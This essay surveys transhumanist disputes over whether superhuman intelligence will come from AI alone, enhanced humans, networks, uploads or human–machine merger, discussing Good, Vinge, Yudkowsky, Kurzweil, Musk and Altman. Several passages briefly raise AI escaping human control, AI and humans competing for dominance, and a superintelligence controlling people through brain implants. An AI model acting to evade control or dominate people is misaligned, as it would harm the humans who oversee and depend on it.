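# Transhumanist disagreements over the route to the Singularity: artificial intelligence, enhanced humans, or networks of both

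## The four routes to superhuman intelligence and what transhumanists dispute

Transhumanism is an intellectual and cultural movement whose adherents believe that people can and should use technology to go beyond the present limits of the human body and mind. The biologist Julian Huxley popularized the word in a 1957 essay, though he was thinking mainly of inner, spiritual development. Today's movement formed in California in the 1980s, first around the futurist FM-2030 (born Fereidoun Esfandiary) and then around the Extropy Institute, which the philosopher Max More helped found. In 1998 the philosophers Nick Bostrom and David Pearce founded the World Transhumanist Association, which later became Humanity+.

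Much of the transhumanist program concerns aging and disease, but its more radical part concerns intelligence. Bostrom (2003), in *The Transhumanist FAQ*, uses "posthuman" for a being whose basic capacities so far exceed those of present humans that it is no longer unambiguously human. He writes that such a being could be a wholly synthetic artificial intelligence, an enhanced "upload" (a copy of a particular brain, running as software), or a biological human profoundly altered by many smaller changes.

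In *The Philosophy of Transhumanism*, More writes that consensus "immediately dissolves" over the rate, shape and risks of progress, and that transhumanism does not imply any specific means or schedule. The anthropologist Abou Farman defines the movement more narrowly. Farman (2022), in *Transhumanism*, places conscious machines at the center of its beliefs, with biological humans eventually becoming obsolete. This is a fair description of one wing, but it fits badly with the genetic engineering and regenerative medicine that More lists among the relevant technologies. Farman also notes that some scholars distinguish between "carbon-based" and "silicon-based" transhumanism.

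The choice of route matters personally to people in the movement. Bostrom writes that many transhumanists would like to become superintelligent themselves, which means far outdoing the best human minds at nearly every intellectual task. If computers alone reach that level first, these transhumanists will not be the first superintelligences.

### Good's argument for an intelligence explosion

The idea that one small lead in intelligence could turn into an enormous one comes from I. J. Good, a British statistician. Good (1965), in *Speculations Concerning the First Ultraintelligent Machine*, defined an ultraintelligent machine as one that can far surpass all the intellectual activities of any person, however clever. His argument then runs:

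1. Designing machines is one of those intellectual activities.
2. An ultraintelligent machine could therefore design even better machines.
3. Those machines could design better ones in turn, and the result would be an "intelligence explosion" that leaves human intelligence far behind.
4. The first ultraintelligent machine is thus the last invention that people need ever make, provided it is "docile enough to tell us how to keep it under control."

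Step 2 doesn't explain why the machine could build something better than itself, and not just something better than people would have built. The philosopher David Chalmers argues in *The Singularity* (2010) that a machine more intelligent than humans will be better than humans at designing machines, so it can design a better machine than the best one humans can design. If humans designed the machine, then it can design one better than itself.

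Good also answered an objection from B. V. Bowden, who had said on British television in 1962 that nobody needs a machine with the intelligence of a man, since it is easier to make human brains by the usual method. Good agreed that a machine of ordinary ability would be a waste of money, but he thought it fairly probable that if anyone could build one, they could build an ultraintelligent one for double the cost. He did not derive the factor of two. He was guessing that the step from human to superhuman intelligence is small compared with the progress needed to reach human level, and much of the later argument depends on whether he was right.

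Chalmers restates the case as three premises. First, there will be AI at least as intelligent as an average human. Second, this will soon lead to AI more intelligent than any human, which he calls AI+. Third, AI+ will soon lead to AI++, or superintelligence, which is at least as far beyond the most intelligent human as that human is beyond a mouse. He qualifies each premise with "absent defeaters," meaning obstacles such as a nuclear war or a decision to stop.

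The third premise is Good's, and it rests on what Chalmers calls the proportionality thesis, which holds that increases in intelligence always bring proportionate increases in the capacity to design intelligent systems. This could be false. If a 10 percent gain in intelligence yields only a 5 percent gain in the next generation, then 2.5 percent, and so on, the gains compound to about 21 percent in total, however many generations follow, and there is no explosion. Intelligence might also be a poor predictor of skill at design. Good offered no evidence on either point, and his definition is not evidence for either.

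Chalmers points out, however, that the argument only requires the thesis to hold for some class of systems over a limited number of steps. It also does not require a single quantity called intelligence. A skill such as programming would be enough, if better programmers can create still better programmers and if the abilities people care about improve along with it.

The first step does not have to be a machine, either. For Chalmers, the test is whether the method that produces a mind is "extendible," meaning that people can easily improve it to get more intelligent minds. Ordinary reproduction is not obviously extendible. Neither is copying a brain into software, because beyond a certain point a more faithful copy is no cleverer than the original, though copies running on fast hardware might speed the search for something better. Programs, learning algorithms and artificial evolution probably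 are extendible. Enhanced human brains fall in between. Chalmers accepts that people with improved brains might find further improvements and so begin an intelligence explosion, but he suspects that the speed and architecture of living tissue would make this "at best a first stage."

### Vinge's four routes

Vernor Vinge, a mathematician at San Diego State University who also wrote science fiction, was the one who put the routes side by side. Vinge (1993), in *The Coming Technological Singularity*, a paper for a NASA-sponsored symposium, argued that technology would soon create entities with greater than human intelligence. He saw four ways in which this might happen:

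- Computers may become "awake" and superhumanly intelligent.
- Large computer networks, together with their users, may "wake up" as a superhumanly intelligent entity.
- Interfaces between people and computers may become so intimate that the users count as superhumanly intelligent.
- Biological science may find ways to improve the natural human intellect.

Vinge called the resulting transformation the Singularity, a word that other writers use in several other senses, and he expected it between 2005 and 2030. Having several routes also made him more confident that one of them would work. This reasoning holds only to the extent that the routes are independent, and he acknowledged that the first three depend largely on better computer hardware, so a stall in hardware would set back all three. Vinge himself described such a stall, in which single neurons might compute far more than most researchers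 believed, so that the machines of 1992 could be ten orders of magnitude short of a brain, and engineers might fail to automate the design work needed for further progress.

The essay's lasting contribution is its contrast between AI and what Vinge called intelligence amplification, or IA. People usually imagine superhuman intelligence as the result of an AI project that builds a mind separate from any human one. In IA, computer networks and interfaces extend the minds that already exist. IA needs no grand project, and most people who advance it do not recognize that they are doing so. Every improvement in people's ability to find and share information counts as a small increase over natural intelligence.

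Vinge thought IA was very likely the easier road. He argued that evolution has already solved the hardest development problems in humans, so building on what we have should be easier than first figuring out what we are and then building machines that are all of that. The weak point in this argument is its assumption that the builders of an AI must understand the human mind before they can match it. Good had only partly shared that assumption. He thought designers would have to learn more about the brain or human thought, but he also expected a large artificial neural network to learn the meanings of words much as a child does, through reward and punishment, before anyone had solved all the problems of semantics. If Good was right about this, IA loses much of its advantage.

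The point at which amplification becomes superhuman is also unclear. Vinge claimed that a person with a PhD and a good workstation could probably get the maximum score on any written intelligence test in existence. But such tests measure differences among ordinary people, and a top score does not show that the person and computer together can design minds better than their own, which is the ability Good's mechanism requires.

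Most of the projects Vinge recommended were modest. He wanted chess tournaments to admit teams of humans and computers, decision-support systems in which user and program guide each other, and local networks that would make a group more effective than its members. The worldwide Internet was progressing fastest, and he thought it might bring on the Singularity before anything else. Direct links to the brain looked harder. A channel of 100 bits per second would already help some stroke victims, but tapping the optic nerve at around a million bits per second would take an enormous web of precisely placed electrodes and a detailed knowledge of how vision works.

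Good had also written that, until someone built an ultraintelligent machine, the best intellectual feats would perhaps come from men and machines in a very close, "symbiotic" relationship. He saw this partnership as a stopgap, but Vinge presented it as a rival route to superhuman intelligence.

What counts as IA has since changed. In conference slides, Vinge (2005) included biological enhancement in IA and listed an Internet that comes alive by itself as a separate path. The underlying contrast still holds, because it concerns whether people are part of what becomes superhuman.

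### Two questions that people run together

When transhumanists argue about "which technology matters most," they often conflate at least two questions: which technology will change people most, and which will first produce superhuman intelligence. A person can consistently answer "biology" to the first and "computers" to the second.

Gregory Stock, who directed a program on medicine, technology and society at UCLA, seems to have done that. In April 2002 he debated the inventor Ray Kurzweil at a gathering of the Foresight Institute, a nanotechnology organization, under the title "BioFuture vs. MachineFuture." A preview on Kurzweil's website, *Kurzweil to debate Stock on 'BioFuture vs. MachineFuture'* (KurzweilAI, 2002), quoted Foresight's president on the two positions. Stock expected genetic engineering to rework human biology extensively, and he expected computers to become more intelligent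 but mostly stay outside the body. Kurzweil accepted the genetic changes but also expected people to merge with computers. The Foresight Institute's announcement included his forecast that by 2040 the nonbiological portion of human intelligence would be far more powerful than the biological.

The debate itself did not match its title. The AI researcher Eliezer Yudkowsky, who was in the audience, reported in a mailing-list post headed *Re: BioLuddites publish primer on Enhancement Wars* that Stock had given pure AI a "tremendous advantage" (Yudkowsky, 2002). Kurzweil, the advocate of the machine future, argued that humans and machines would integrate throughout and that AI would never pull ahead. Yudkowsky was not a neutral witness, since he favored the AI-first view and thought Kurzweil had lost. Bradbury (2002), replying on the same list, found Kurzweil's arguments more concrete. Still,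 the position Yudkowsky attributes to Stock is coherent, because one can hold that genetic changes would do the most to remake people and that machines would nevertheless be more intelligent than those people.

Finney (2002) made this slip in the same thread. He had not attended the debate, but described it as being about which technology would be more important in the major changes ahead. He sided with Kurzweil because he expected machine technology to advance faster, given the caution that anyone must take with the genome of a child who cannot consent. The faster technology may reach superhuman intelligence first, but it will not necessarily change people most, since a slow technology that alters inherited genes could change them more than a fast one that leaves their bodies alone. The magazine Reason gave another account, in which the two men were debating the relative importance of nanotechnology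 and biotechnology.

The two answers can still affect each other through timing. Bostrom estimated that it would take at least forty or fifty years to develop and test inheritable genetic enhancement, bring it into wide use, and wait for enough enhanced children to grow up. He expected more powerful methods to arrive in the meantime, so he doubted that such changes would ever have a large impact on the world. On this view, whichever route reaches superhuman intelligence first may also become the means of changing people. Someone who answers "biology" to the first question therefore needs a reason to think there is enough time for biological methods to work.

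### The main positions

Six positions recur in the literature, including two absent from Vinge's list of four: molecular manufacturing and uploading. Molecular manufacturing is the engineer Eric Drexler's proposal to build objects atom by atom with programmable machines called assemblers. It would lead to superintelligence only indirectly. Bostrom expects it to yield compact computers that perform at least 10²¹ operations per second, and probably to make uploading possible, but whose minds would use this technology remains open. The economist Robin Hanson advocates uploading and has argued that copied minds could arrive before human-level AI of any other kind. An upload on a computer a thousand times as powerful as a brain would think a thousand times as fast. Bostrom counts this as a weak form of superintelligence because the mind would be faster but no deeper.

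Good's intellectual heirs relied entirely on machines. Yudkowsky opens his later *Intelligence Explosion Microeconomics* with Good's 1965 paragraph, and the Singularity Institute, the nonprofit he helped to found, suspected that AI was primarily a software problem that would require new insight. Kurzweil saw the obstacles to merging humans with machines differently. His slides from the Foresight debate, *Technology in the 21st Century* (2002), answered objections about limited resources, inadequate software and ethics. Arguably, the harder problem for a merger is the one Vinge identified, connecting machines to the living brain.

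Some people fit more than one of these rows. Vinge, for example, took both networks and interfaces seriously, and in his 2005 slides he cited Stock's book *Metaman* for the idea of a living Internet.

| Position and holders | Main driver | Kind of change | Main hurdle | Who or what becomes superintelligent |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| AI alone (Good, Yudkowsky) | Machines that design better machines | A runaway, possibly abrupt | Software that needs new insight | Machines separate from people |
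| Merger (Kurzweil) | Computing that moves into the body and brain | Continuous, as the nonbiological share of the mind grows | High-bandwidth links to living brains | People whose thinking is mostly nonbiological |
| Biology (Stock) | Genetic engineering | Gradual, over generations | Safety, consent and the decades a generation takes | Enhanced descendants, though Stock reportedly gave machines the advantage |
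| Networks (Vinge) | The Internet and its users | Gradual growth, perhaps with a sudden awakening | Making a group think better than its members | The network and its users together |
| Molecular manufacturing (Drexler) | Assemblers that can copy themselves | Fast once the first assembler works | Building the first assembler | Whatever uses the new hardware: AI, uploads or rebuilt people |
| Uploading (Hanson) | Brain scanning and simulation | A jump at the first working copy, then rapid copying and speed-up | Scanning and modeling neurons in enough detail | Software copies of particular people |

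## The case that artificial intelligence will get there alone

Good's mechanism does not by itself favor machines. Yudkowsky's own summary of the debate shows this, in an essay that MIRI (2007) published on its blog. (MIRI, the Machine Intelligence Research Institute, is the later name of the Singularity Institute.) He sorted ideas about the Singularity into three "schools":

- Accelerating Change, Kurzweil's school, holds that technology feeds on itself, so that progress speeds up along smooth and fairly predictable curves.
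- Event Horizon, Vinge's school, holds that minds smarter than ours will make the future far stranger than most science fiction, and perhaps impossible to predict.
- Intelligence Explosion, Yudkowsky's own school, expects Good's runaway.

Yudkowsky illustrated the intelligence explosion with people who have brain-computer interfaces and would probably use their augmented intelligence to design the next generation of interfaces. But the strong version of the claim favors machines, because it requires progress to begin running at the speed of transistors. Better genes can't achieve that, since a brain with better genes still runs on neurons. An interface can't fully achieve it either, as long as some steps have to pass through the brain. The case for AI alone therefore depends on what software minds could do that brains cannot.

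### The advantages of software

Bostrom lists many such advantages in his book *Superintelligence* (2014), and the research group AI Impacts reproduces the passage in *Sources of advantage for digital agents over biological agents*. The ones that matter most for the choice of route are these:

- Speed: by Bostrom's figures, neurons fire at most about 200 times per second, while a modern processor runs at about 2 billion cycles per second.
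- Copying: it takes more than twenty years to raise and educate a scientist, but once a program has the same skills, its owners can make another in the time it takes to transfer the files.
- Editing: engineers, or the AI itself, can change the program, test the change on a copy and discard it if it fails.
- Shared knowledge: one copy can pass on what it has learned directly, whereas people have to teach each other through speech and writing.
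- Added hardware: the skull and the body's energy supply limit the size of a brain, but a computer can fill a building and its owners can add another building.
- No generation time: an improved program can replace its predecessor as soon as it works, but parents who choose better genes for a child must wait for the child to grow up.

The ten-million-fold gap in clock speed overstates the computer's advantage, because the brain's billions of neurons all work at once. A processor that had to imitate them one after another could easily be slower than the brain. Yudkowsky (2008), in a chapter of *Global Catastrophic Risks*, made a more careful argument from physics. The fastest nerve fibers carry signals at about 150 meters per second, half a millionth of the speed of light, and each operation at a synapse uses more than a million times the minimum energy that thermodynamics requires. He concluded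 that a brain could in principle run a million times as fast without being any smaller or colder. A human mind at that speed would experience a year every 31 seconds. This argument concerns only what physics permits, and the first human-level AI might be far slower.

AI is easier to edit than a human brain, but the advantage is less direct than Yudkowsky pictured. He imagined an AI that could rewrite its own code from scratch. Most of a modern neural network's ability lies in billions of numbers set during training, which nobody fully understands, so developers usually improve a system by training a better successor. They can still run thousands of experiments that no ethics board would allow on a human brain.

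Bostrom points out that fairly minor differences in brain volume and wiring between humans and other apes have had enormous consequences, and that machines allow far greater changes. Yudkowsky puts the human advantage over chimpanzees at about threefold in the brain as a whole and sixfold in the prefrontal cortex, though he doubted that a thousand times the hardware would give anything like a thousand times the intelligence. I think this comparison also supports the case for enhanced humans, because evolution made the difference in living tissue by changing genes, which is encouraging for anyone who hopes to do so again. For the comparison to favor AI, its advocates must also argue that machines can make such changes sooner and keep making them for longer.

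### Moravec's hardware and Yudkowsky's software

In 1992, the company Thinking Machines held a workshop on how to build a machine that thinks. Vinge reports that most of the participants agreed with the roboticist Hans Moravec's estimate that computers would match the raw power of a brain in ten to forty years, or between 2002 and 2032.

Moravec did not think people had to stay behind. In 1988 he proposed scanning a human brain into a computer neuron by neuron. But people who remained unmodified would presumably not lead the world that followed. Vinge mentions a scenario of Moravec's in which the transition is gentle and "old-style humans get the earth," while competition is hard everywhere else.

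Yudkowsky thought futurists talked about hardware mainly because it is easy to chart. He treated computing power and understanding as partial substitutes, so the more powerful the computers, the less AI developers need to know about how intelligence works. Natural selection is the extreme case, since it produced human intelligence through vast trial and error, without any understanding.

If this is right, it undercuts Vinge's main reason for expecting intelligence amplification to be easier, which was that AI researchers would first have to figure out what human minds are. The record since then supports Yudkowsky on this point. Developers built the leading AI systems of the 2020s by training large networks with huge amounts of computing power, without a full theory of how those networks think. Researchers trying to improve living brains can't work this way, because trial and error on that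 scale would harm a great many people.

### Why enhancement would come too late

Yudkowsky considered both AI and human enhancement at the start of his career. He chose AI mainly because he did not expect any enhancement that takes people beyond the human range to arrive in time to affect self-improving AI.

He doubted biology partly for practical reasons. He feared that regulators would not approve the experiments, and he noted that even geniuses take years to learn their art. He also thought that the brain tolerates little interference, and that the risk of insanity grows the further anyone moves it from its natural design. Finally, he counted only gains that went beyond the existing human range. Raising an average person to an IQ of 140 would add one more person of a kind that already exists, and caffeine or piracetam, a drug some people take to improve their thinking, would not make anyone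 substantially smarter than Einstein.

A million extra people with an IQ of 140 would probably speed up science a great deal, but some of them would work on AI, so this sort of enhancement might just as well make advanced AI arrive sooner.

Against uploading, Yudkowsky gave a different argument, about the order in which technologies must arrive:

1. A computer that simulates a brain in every relevant detail needs more power than the brain itself has.
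2. Before scanners are good enough to copy a whole brain, researchers will have had years of very detailed pictures of neural circuits to learn from.
3. To make the copy smarter, engineers must also understand how the parts of the brain contribute to intelligence.
4. Anyone with that much computing power and knowledge could already have built an AI.

He compared the project to enlarging a bird until it is the size of a Boeing 747, and argued that it would be easier to build the 747 and then have it upgrade the bird. Bostrom took a similar view in *Five ways the superintelligence revolution might happen*, a 2014 article in The Conversation. He expected that work on copying brains would probably lead to "neuromorphic" AI, which borrows from the brain's design, before it produced even a distorted copy of a human mind.

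I find this argument fairly strong against the slow and careful upgrading of uploads, which was Yudkowsky's target, but weaker against uploading in general. Step 3 applies only to people who want to improve the copy. Someone who ran it faster and made more copies would already have two of the software advantages, without a theory of intelligence. Yudkowsky also assumed that the scanner would probably come from molecular manufacturing, which would supply extremely powerful computers at the same time. In a footnote, he acknowledged that the nanotechnology researcher Ralph Merkle had suggested ordinary progress in microscopy might be enough. In that case, an AI project might not have a large surplus of computing power to exploit first.

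If AI reaches superintelligence first, transhumanists who want to become superintelligent themselves may still be able to do so afterwards. Bostrom expected that a superintelligence could quickly develop human enhancement, uploading and molecular manufacturing. Yudkowsky noted that a mind running a million times as fast as ours would have over 19,000 years of thinking time in a week. He imagined it using that week to find a short path to molecular manufacturing, though he admitted he did not know the path. This outcome depends on the AI doing what people want, a condition Good had already set.

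How long people would have to wait, and whether they could catch up, depends on how AI affects the pace of progress. Yudkowsky's quarrel with Kurzweil was largely about this. In *How Kurzweil lost the Singularity*, Yudkowsky (2002) describes asking him why AIs that think a million times as fast as people would not speed up technology. Kurzweil reportedly answered that this was another reason to expect Moore's law, the regular doubling of computing power, to stay on course. By the same account, he predicted superhuman AI for 2029 but did not expect events to start outrunning human comprehension before 2040, which would give people about a decade to join the machines. If fast AIs do the research and progress moves at their speed, that decade could shrink to almost nothing. This is an opponent's account of Kurzweil's view, but it explains how two people could both expect superhuman AI and disagree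 about whether humans would be part of what followed.

### Hutter on the limits of the brain

In *Can Intelligence Explode?* (2012), the AI researcher Marcus Hutter wrote that physical and biological limitations probably do not allow a singularity based on drugs or genetic engineering, which is a stronger claim than saying that biology would be late. He made the claim in one sentence and did not specify the limitations.

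In discussing brain-computer interfaces, Hutter holds that the cognitive capacity of a human brain is bounded and so cannot explode. The capacity of a brain with technology attached might explode, but all the growth would take place in the artificial part, until the biological part was superfluous. He therefore regards amplification through interfaces as temporary, ending either when it breaks down or when the person in effect becomes software.

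Hutter defines the singularity as infinite change in finite time, which he thinks the laws of physics will probably rule out for computers as well. It is more useful to compare how far each route can go before it reaches its limits, and on that he has a good case. Today's computers are so far from the physical limits that he expects progress toward those limits to transform the world, even if the change is never infinite.

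Even if the brain has a limit, that limit may be well above the present human level. Genetic engineering might produce people far more intelligent than anyone alive today, and they might start an intelligence explosion that software then continued. Hutter's argument is much more about where the process ends than about who begins it. His software route also includes uploads, so some of the resulting minds could once have been human. Similarly, Bostrom called enhancing human cognition first perhaps the most attractive path, but he did not think it would let people "keep up with the machines."

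### More's objection, and the reply from copying and speed

Max More had no doubt that human-level AI would come, but in a 1998 exchange about Vinge's ideas he doubted that superintelligence would follow quickly. He pointed out that human-level minds already exist and that human cognitive scientists have not produced anything smarter. He saw no reason why AIs of the same ability should do better. A post on the economics site Econlib later made a similar point, that even people with high IQs who devote their lives to studying intelligence do not seem to get smarter.

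The Econlib version of the objection is easy to answer, because people cannot rewrite their brains. Yudkowsky observed that our knowledge has grown enormously while our brains have stayed much the same for ten thousand years. More's version is harder to dismiss, because cognitive scientists were free to build a smarter mind out of anything they liked, and by 1998 they had not done it.

The usual reply is that the owners of an AI researcher with only human ability could soon make thousands of copies and run them day and night, perhaps much faster than a human brain runs. Max More anticipated much of this. He argued that a community of humans can already match one fast thinker by dividing up the work, and that speed makes little difference without fundamentally better ideas about intelligence. He added that fast minds would still have to wait for experiments and cooperate with slower people.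 He granted that millions of such minds working together would bring "impressively swift improvements," but he did not expect a radical break.

Vinge had supplied an example for More's side when he asked whether a dog's mind running at very high speed would gain any human insight from a thousand years of "doggy living". Presumably it would not, but the AI in this argument is at human level, and a thousand years of human thinking has produced a great deal. A community also cannot always replace a fast thinker, because when each idea depends on the one before, adding people does not speed up the work as faster thinking would.

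More's best point is that progress has to wait for experiments, but the length of the wait depends on the kind of experiment. A new chip factory takes years to build however clever its designers are, while a new learning algorithm can be tested on a computer. Forethought's *Three types of intelligence explosion* distinguishes three feedback loops, in which AI improves software, chip technology and chip production. In its account, the software loop has the shortest delays, since the wait is for new models to train, and the paper predicts that AI will automate that loop first. If software gains alone can sustain the process, much of the friction that More described comes too late to stop it. Still, a thousand copies of a researcher would have to share whatever computers were available for experiments. People can now test how much this matters by measuring how AI systems perform at AI research,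 which nobody could do in 1998.

Vinge responded to More without rebutting him. He remarked that most people he met found human-level AI harder to believe in than the step beyond it, and then sketched a future in which human-level AI never arrives. In this scenario, software effectiveness grows only with the logarithm of hardware power, so each tenfold increase in computing power adds the same fixed amount. Vinge did not claim that this was true, but if it were, continuing to add hardware would help much less than advocates of AI suppose.

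Max More thought that enormous improvements in intelligence might take "years or decades or even centuries." Such a delay would give slower routes time to matter. He thought superintelligence would most likely come from a better integration of humans and machines.

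## The case that people will merge with their machines

Ray Kurzweil's view of the future centers on the integration of humans and machines that More hoped for. Kurzweil accepts much of the case for AI alone. In *Singularity Chat with Vernor Vinge and Ray Kurzweil* (2002), an online discussion, he said that a machine that reaches human intelligence "will necessarily soar past it." But he disagrees with Good and Yudkowsky about where the machines will end up. In a 2001 essay for the website Edge, he wrote that the machines' main effect will be to enhance human intelligence, because people will put them inside their own brains.

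He also uses "Singularity" differently. In the essay, it means a merger of human and machine intelligence, during which change becomes so fast that it looks like a rupture in history. The arrival of superhuman AI doesn't count by itself, and in the chat he called it "merely" the means by which technology will keep growing in power.

### The law of accelerating returns

Kurzweil's confidence rests on what he calls the law of accelerating returns. In *Max More and Ray Kurzweil on the Singularity* (2002), an exchange of letters, he explains that technology speeds up because "each new stage provides more powerful tools to create the next stage." Engineers, for example, design new chips on computers that run on older ones. In his equations, knowledge of how to build computers makes computers better, and better computers add to that knowledge faster. He thinks biological evolution worked the same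 way and that technology continues it.

The law does not depend on any single invention. Engineers kept shrinking vacuum tubes until the tubes could no longer hold a vacuum, then switched to transistors. By Kurzweil's count, the integrated circuits of Moore's law were the fifth technology to sustain computing's exponential growth, and he expected three-dimensional circuits to be the sixth. In his data, the doubling time also shrank, from three years in the early twentieth century to one year around 2000.

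From this he concluded in 2001 that the whole twentieth century had amounted to about 25 years of change at the current rate, and that the twenty-first would amount to 20,000. These figures are much less reliable than the ones for computing, because people can count calculations per dollar but have no agreed way to measure a year of progress.

More raised a different doubt in their exchange, that forecasts tend to ignore economic, political and cultural obstacles. He pointed out that businesses had used computers for decades before productivity visibly improved, because practice lags behind technology. Kurzweil replied that two world wars and the Great Depression had barely disturbed the underlying trends. That is decent evidence about computing, but weaker evidence about a device that doctors must put into healthy people's heads, which requires a kind of permission that no earlier generation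 of computers needed.

### From biotechnology to a mostly nonbiological mind

In *The Singularity Is Near* (2005), Kurzweil describes three overlapping revolutions, in genetics, nanotechnology and robotics. By robotics he mainly means AI. Put in order, his forecast runs roughly as follows:

1. Biotechnology lets people reprogram their own biology, so that they stay healthy and live long enough to benefit from what comes next.
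2. Nanotechnology produces "nanobots," robots about the size of a blood cell, which reach the brain through its capillaries without surgery and exchange signals with neurons.
3. AI running on these devices, and on computers linked to them, becomes part of people's thinking and then outgrows the biological part.

The third step follows from a comparison in the Edge essay. Kurzweil estimated the biological intelligence of all humanity at 10²⁶ calculations per second and said it would still be of that order in fifty years. Machines had about a millionth of that in 2001, but their share was growing exponentially. Stock, his opponent in the 2002 debate, would have disputed the assumption that biological intelligence would stay about the same. Kurzweil expected the machine share to grow within each brain too. A brain has about a hundred trillion connections, and he expected nanobots to multiply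 that number by a million.

His views have changed little since. In *The Singularity Is Nearer* (2024), he predicts that nanobots will link the brain's outer layers to computers in the cloud during the 2030s. The Hungarian news item *2045-re milliószorosára nőhet az emberi intelligencia egy neves jövőkutató szerint* (itmania.hu, September 2026) reported that he still expects the merger by 2045, with intelligence growing as much as a millionfold.

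*AI visionary Ray Kurzweil is joining a Silicon Valley startup* (Oreskovic, 2026) reports that Kurzweil also became an adviser that month to Subsense, a company that wants people to inhale charged nanoparticles through the nose. A cap with magnetic coils would then use the particles to read or stimulate neurons. "Ultimately, we want to merge [the smartphone] with the brain," he said at the announcement. The cap on display was a non-working mock-up, and the company was still experimenting on mice. In 2001 Kurzweil had written that animal experiments had already shown the basic feasibility of nanobots that interact with neurons.

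Kurzweil expected researchers to work out in detail how the brain functions, then use that knowledge both to build human-level AI and to connect it to people. But as the previous section explained, developers built the AI of the 2020s without any such understanding. Progress on the interface has been slow, so AI is now far ahead of it, which is the order of events that the AI-first camp predicted.

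The gap might still close if AI does much of the research, as Bostrom expected a superintelligence to do. OpenAI's *Investing in Merge Labs* (2026) says that AI will speed up the bioengineering, neuroscience and device engineering behind one project to merge people with machines. Kurzweil would then be right that people will merge with their machines, even though machines would have surpassed human intelligence first.

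### Join or be left behind

Kurzweil told Vinge's audience that people will have to merge with the technology to avoid being "crushed" by the Singularity, and that those who do will be able to keep up with it. Vinge credited a similar idea to Moravec, who had pointed out that anyone who keeps pace with improving intelligence never sees a singularity, because the change is incomprehensible only to those who stay behind.

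Kurzweil himself doesn't expect people who stay unenhanced to fare badly. He expects machine intelligence to look after them as their "transcendent servants," using a trivial part of its capacity to meet all their needs. The science fiction editor Gardner Dozois, who hosted the chat, asked why such superior beings would bother. Kurzweil answered that they would want to preserve this knowledge "for a while anyway," as people today value things from the past. That is a weak guarantee, and the unenhanced have a strong reason to worry if it fails. But if it holds, people don't need to merge with machines to live well.

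Elon Musk, who founded the brain-implant company Neuralink in 2016, turned the point into an argument for building the devices now. Fortune (2022) quotes him as saying that "even in a benign A.I. scenario, we will be left behind," but that with a brain-machine interface "we can actually go along for the ride." Sam Altman, the head of OpenAI, gave a darker reason in 2017. Altman, in *The Merge*, argues that two species that both want to dominate the planet will come into conflict, so everyone should be on one team. He called a merge "probably our best-case scenario." The alternative he saw was for humans to serve as the "biological bootloader for digital intelligence" and then fade away. (A bootloader is the small program that starts a computer's main system and hands over control.)

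Musk's argument is about ability and Altman's is about goals, so they call for different remedies. A faster connection to a computer might help a person keep up, but it would not make an AI want what people want. Altman allowed that the merge might consist of everyone becoming close friends with a chatbot, which might bring peace but would not make people more intelligent. His argument also has trouble explaining why humans fight each other, since they are already one species.

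Another problem with merging as a defense is that people do not need to join a friendly AI to be safe, and they should not give a hostile one a link into their brains. Fortune made the second point about Neuralink, noting that superintelligent machines could use a two-way implant to control people as easily as people could use it to stay in charge. Musk's version avoids this problem because the AI is benign and people merge because they want to take part in what it does. This is a good reason for a transhumanist to merge, but it falls well short of showing that everyone must.

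Musk may have softened his view. IBTimes UK's *Elon Musk Says Humanity Serving as Biological Bootloader for Machine Intelligence* (2026) reports that he now thinks humanity could count spreading superintelligence beyond Earth as a success, though he still warns about the dangers of AI. Altman has kept his forecast but states it more calmly. "The merge happens slowly," he wrote in a later post that TechRadar quotes.

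The companies describe their goals more modestly than their founders do. Neuralink says on its website that it wants to restore autonomy to people with unmet medical needs today and "unlock human potential tomorrow." For now it is recruiting people with quadriplegia to control computers through an implant with 1,024 electrodes. Musk has promised "superhuman cybernetic abilities," according to The News International's *Musk claims Neuralink could give humans superhuman abilities* (2026).

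Altman co-founded Merge Labs in a personal capacity. In January 2026, the company announced $252 million in funding, some of it from OpenAI. According to OpenAI, Merge Labs' long-term mission is to bridge biological and artificial intelligence to "maximize human ability, agency, and experience." In Core Memory's *OpenAI and Sam Altman Back A Bold New Take*, the founders said they would first explore ultrasound, which can reach centimeters into the brain, together with proteins that make neural activity easier to detect. They plan to start with patients and eventually offer the device to as many people as possible. One founder, Alex Blania, said the work still carried a lot of scientific risk and would probably take many years.

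Blania also called such a device as important as human-level AI, because it would make AI "meaningful to us." He was talking about imagination and experience, and did not mention competition. The pressure to compete may come from other people rather than from machines. Bloomberg's *Altman's Merge Raises $252 Million to Link Brains and Computers* (2026) describes investors who expect people to be willing, "and perhaps compelled," to augment their brains. A worker whose rivals all have implants could feel obliged to get one even if machines pose no threat.

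A fast connection also seems unlikely to be enough for people to keep up with a superintelligence. Someone who can send it questions by thought still has to understand the answers with an ordinary brain. Kurzweil recognized this in 2001, when he wrote that the merger would need more than "one thin pipe" between the brain and a computer. He wanted nonbiological intelligence at billions of places in the brain, so that the added hardware would take part in the thinking. Current implants are much closer to a single narrow connection than to what he described.

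### Enhanced or replaced

If Kurzweil's version worked and someone's intelligence grew a millionfold while the original brain stayed the same, the brain would contribute about one millionth of the total, the same share as 86,000 of the 86 billion neurons in a human brain. Its loss might make little difference. Hutter concluded that the biological part would become superfluous. Kurzweil doesn't deny this, and told Vinge and Dozois that people would first merge with the machines and then "evolve into" them.

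Kurzweil nevertheless insists that the result is human. He said in 2002 that the new intelligence emerges from human civilization and that "it's not an alien invasion." He added that people would be closer to their machines than they are to ants. Vinge replied, "The early machines anyway," which Kurzweil conceded was a good point. In Fortune's *Will AI ever attain consciousness?* (2026), Kurzweil also argues that humans are by definition the beings who expand how they think, and that putting language and purpose into a machine is already a way of "expanding who we are."

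These answers apply too broadly. By Kurzweil's standard, AI systems that are never connected to a brain are also human, including one that outlives everyone. He may be entitled to use the word "human" that way, and someone who cares mostly about the future of civilization may find it comforting. But it doesn't help a person who is deciding whether to accept the nanobots and wants to know whether he or she will still exist afterwards.

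In *The Singularity Is Near*, Kurzweil argues that a person is a pattern that persists while its material changes, much as a river keeps its shape while the water flows through. People still consider someone the same person after the body has replaced most of its cells. He admits that a copy of a living person would be somebody else, since the original would still exist. A merger avoids this difficulty because it happens gradually and creates no second person.

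The philosopher Susan Schneider disputes this. In a passage that Fortune reprints beside Kurzweil's, she allows that microchips might replace the parts of the brain responsible for consciousness, but warns that after too many changes "the person who remains may not even be you." People who enhance themselves, she argues, might die in the process without knowing it. The comparison with cells doesn't answer her objection, because new cells keep the pattern roughly as it was, whereas enhancement is meant to change it.

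Kurzweil's defenders can reply that adults have very different knowledge, abilities and desires from those they had at three, yet nobody mourns the three-year-old. This seems fair for modest enhancements, and perhaps for quite large ones made slowly. It is less convincing for a millionfold change, because a child's mind grows into an adult's by developing the brain it already has, whereas most of a merged mind would come from outside the brain.

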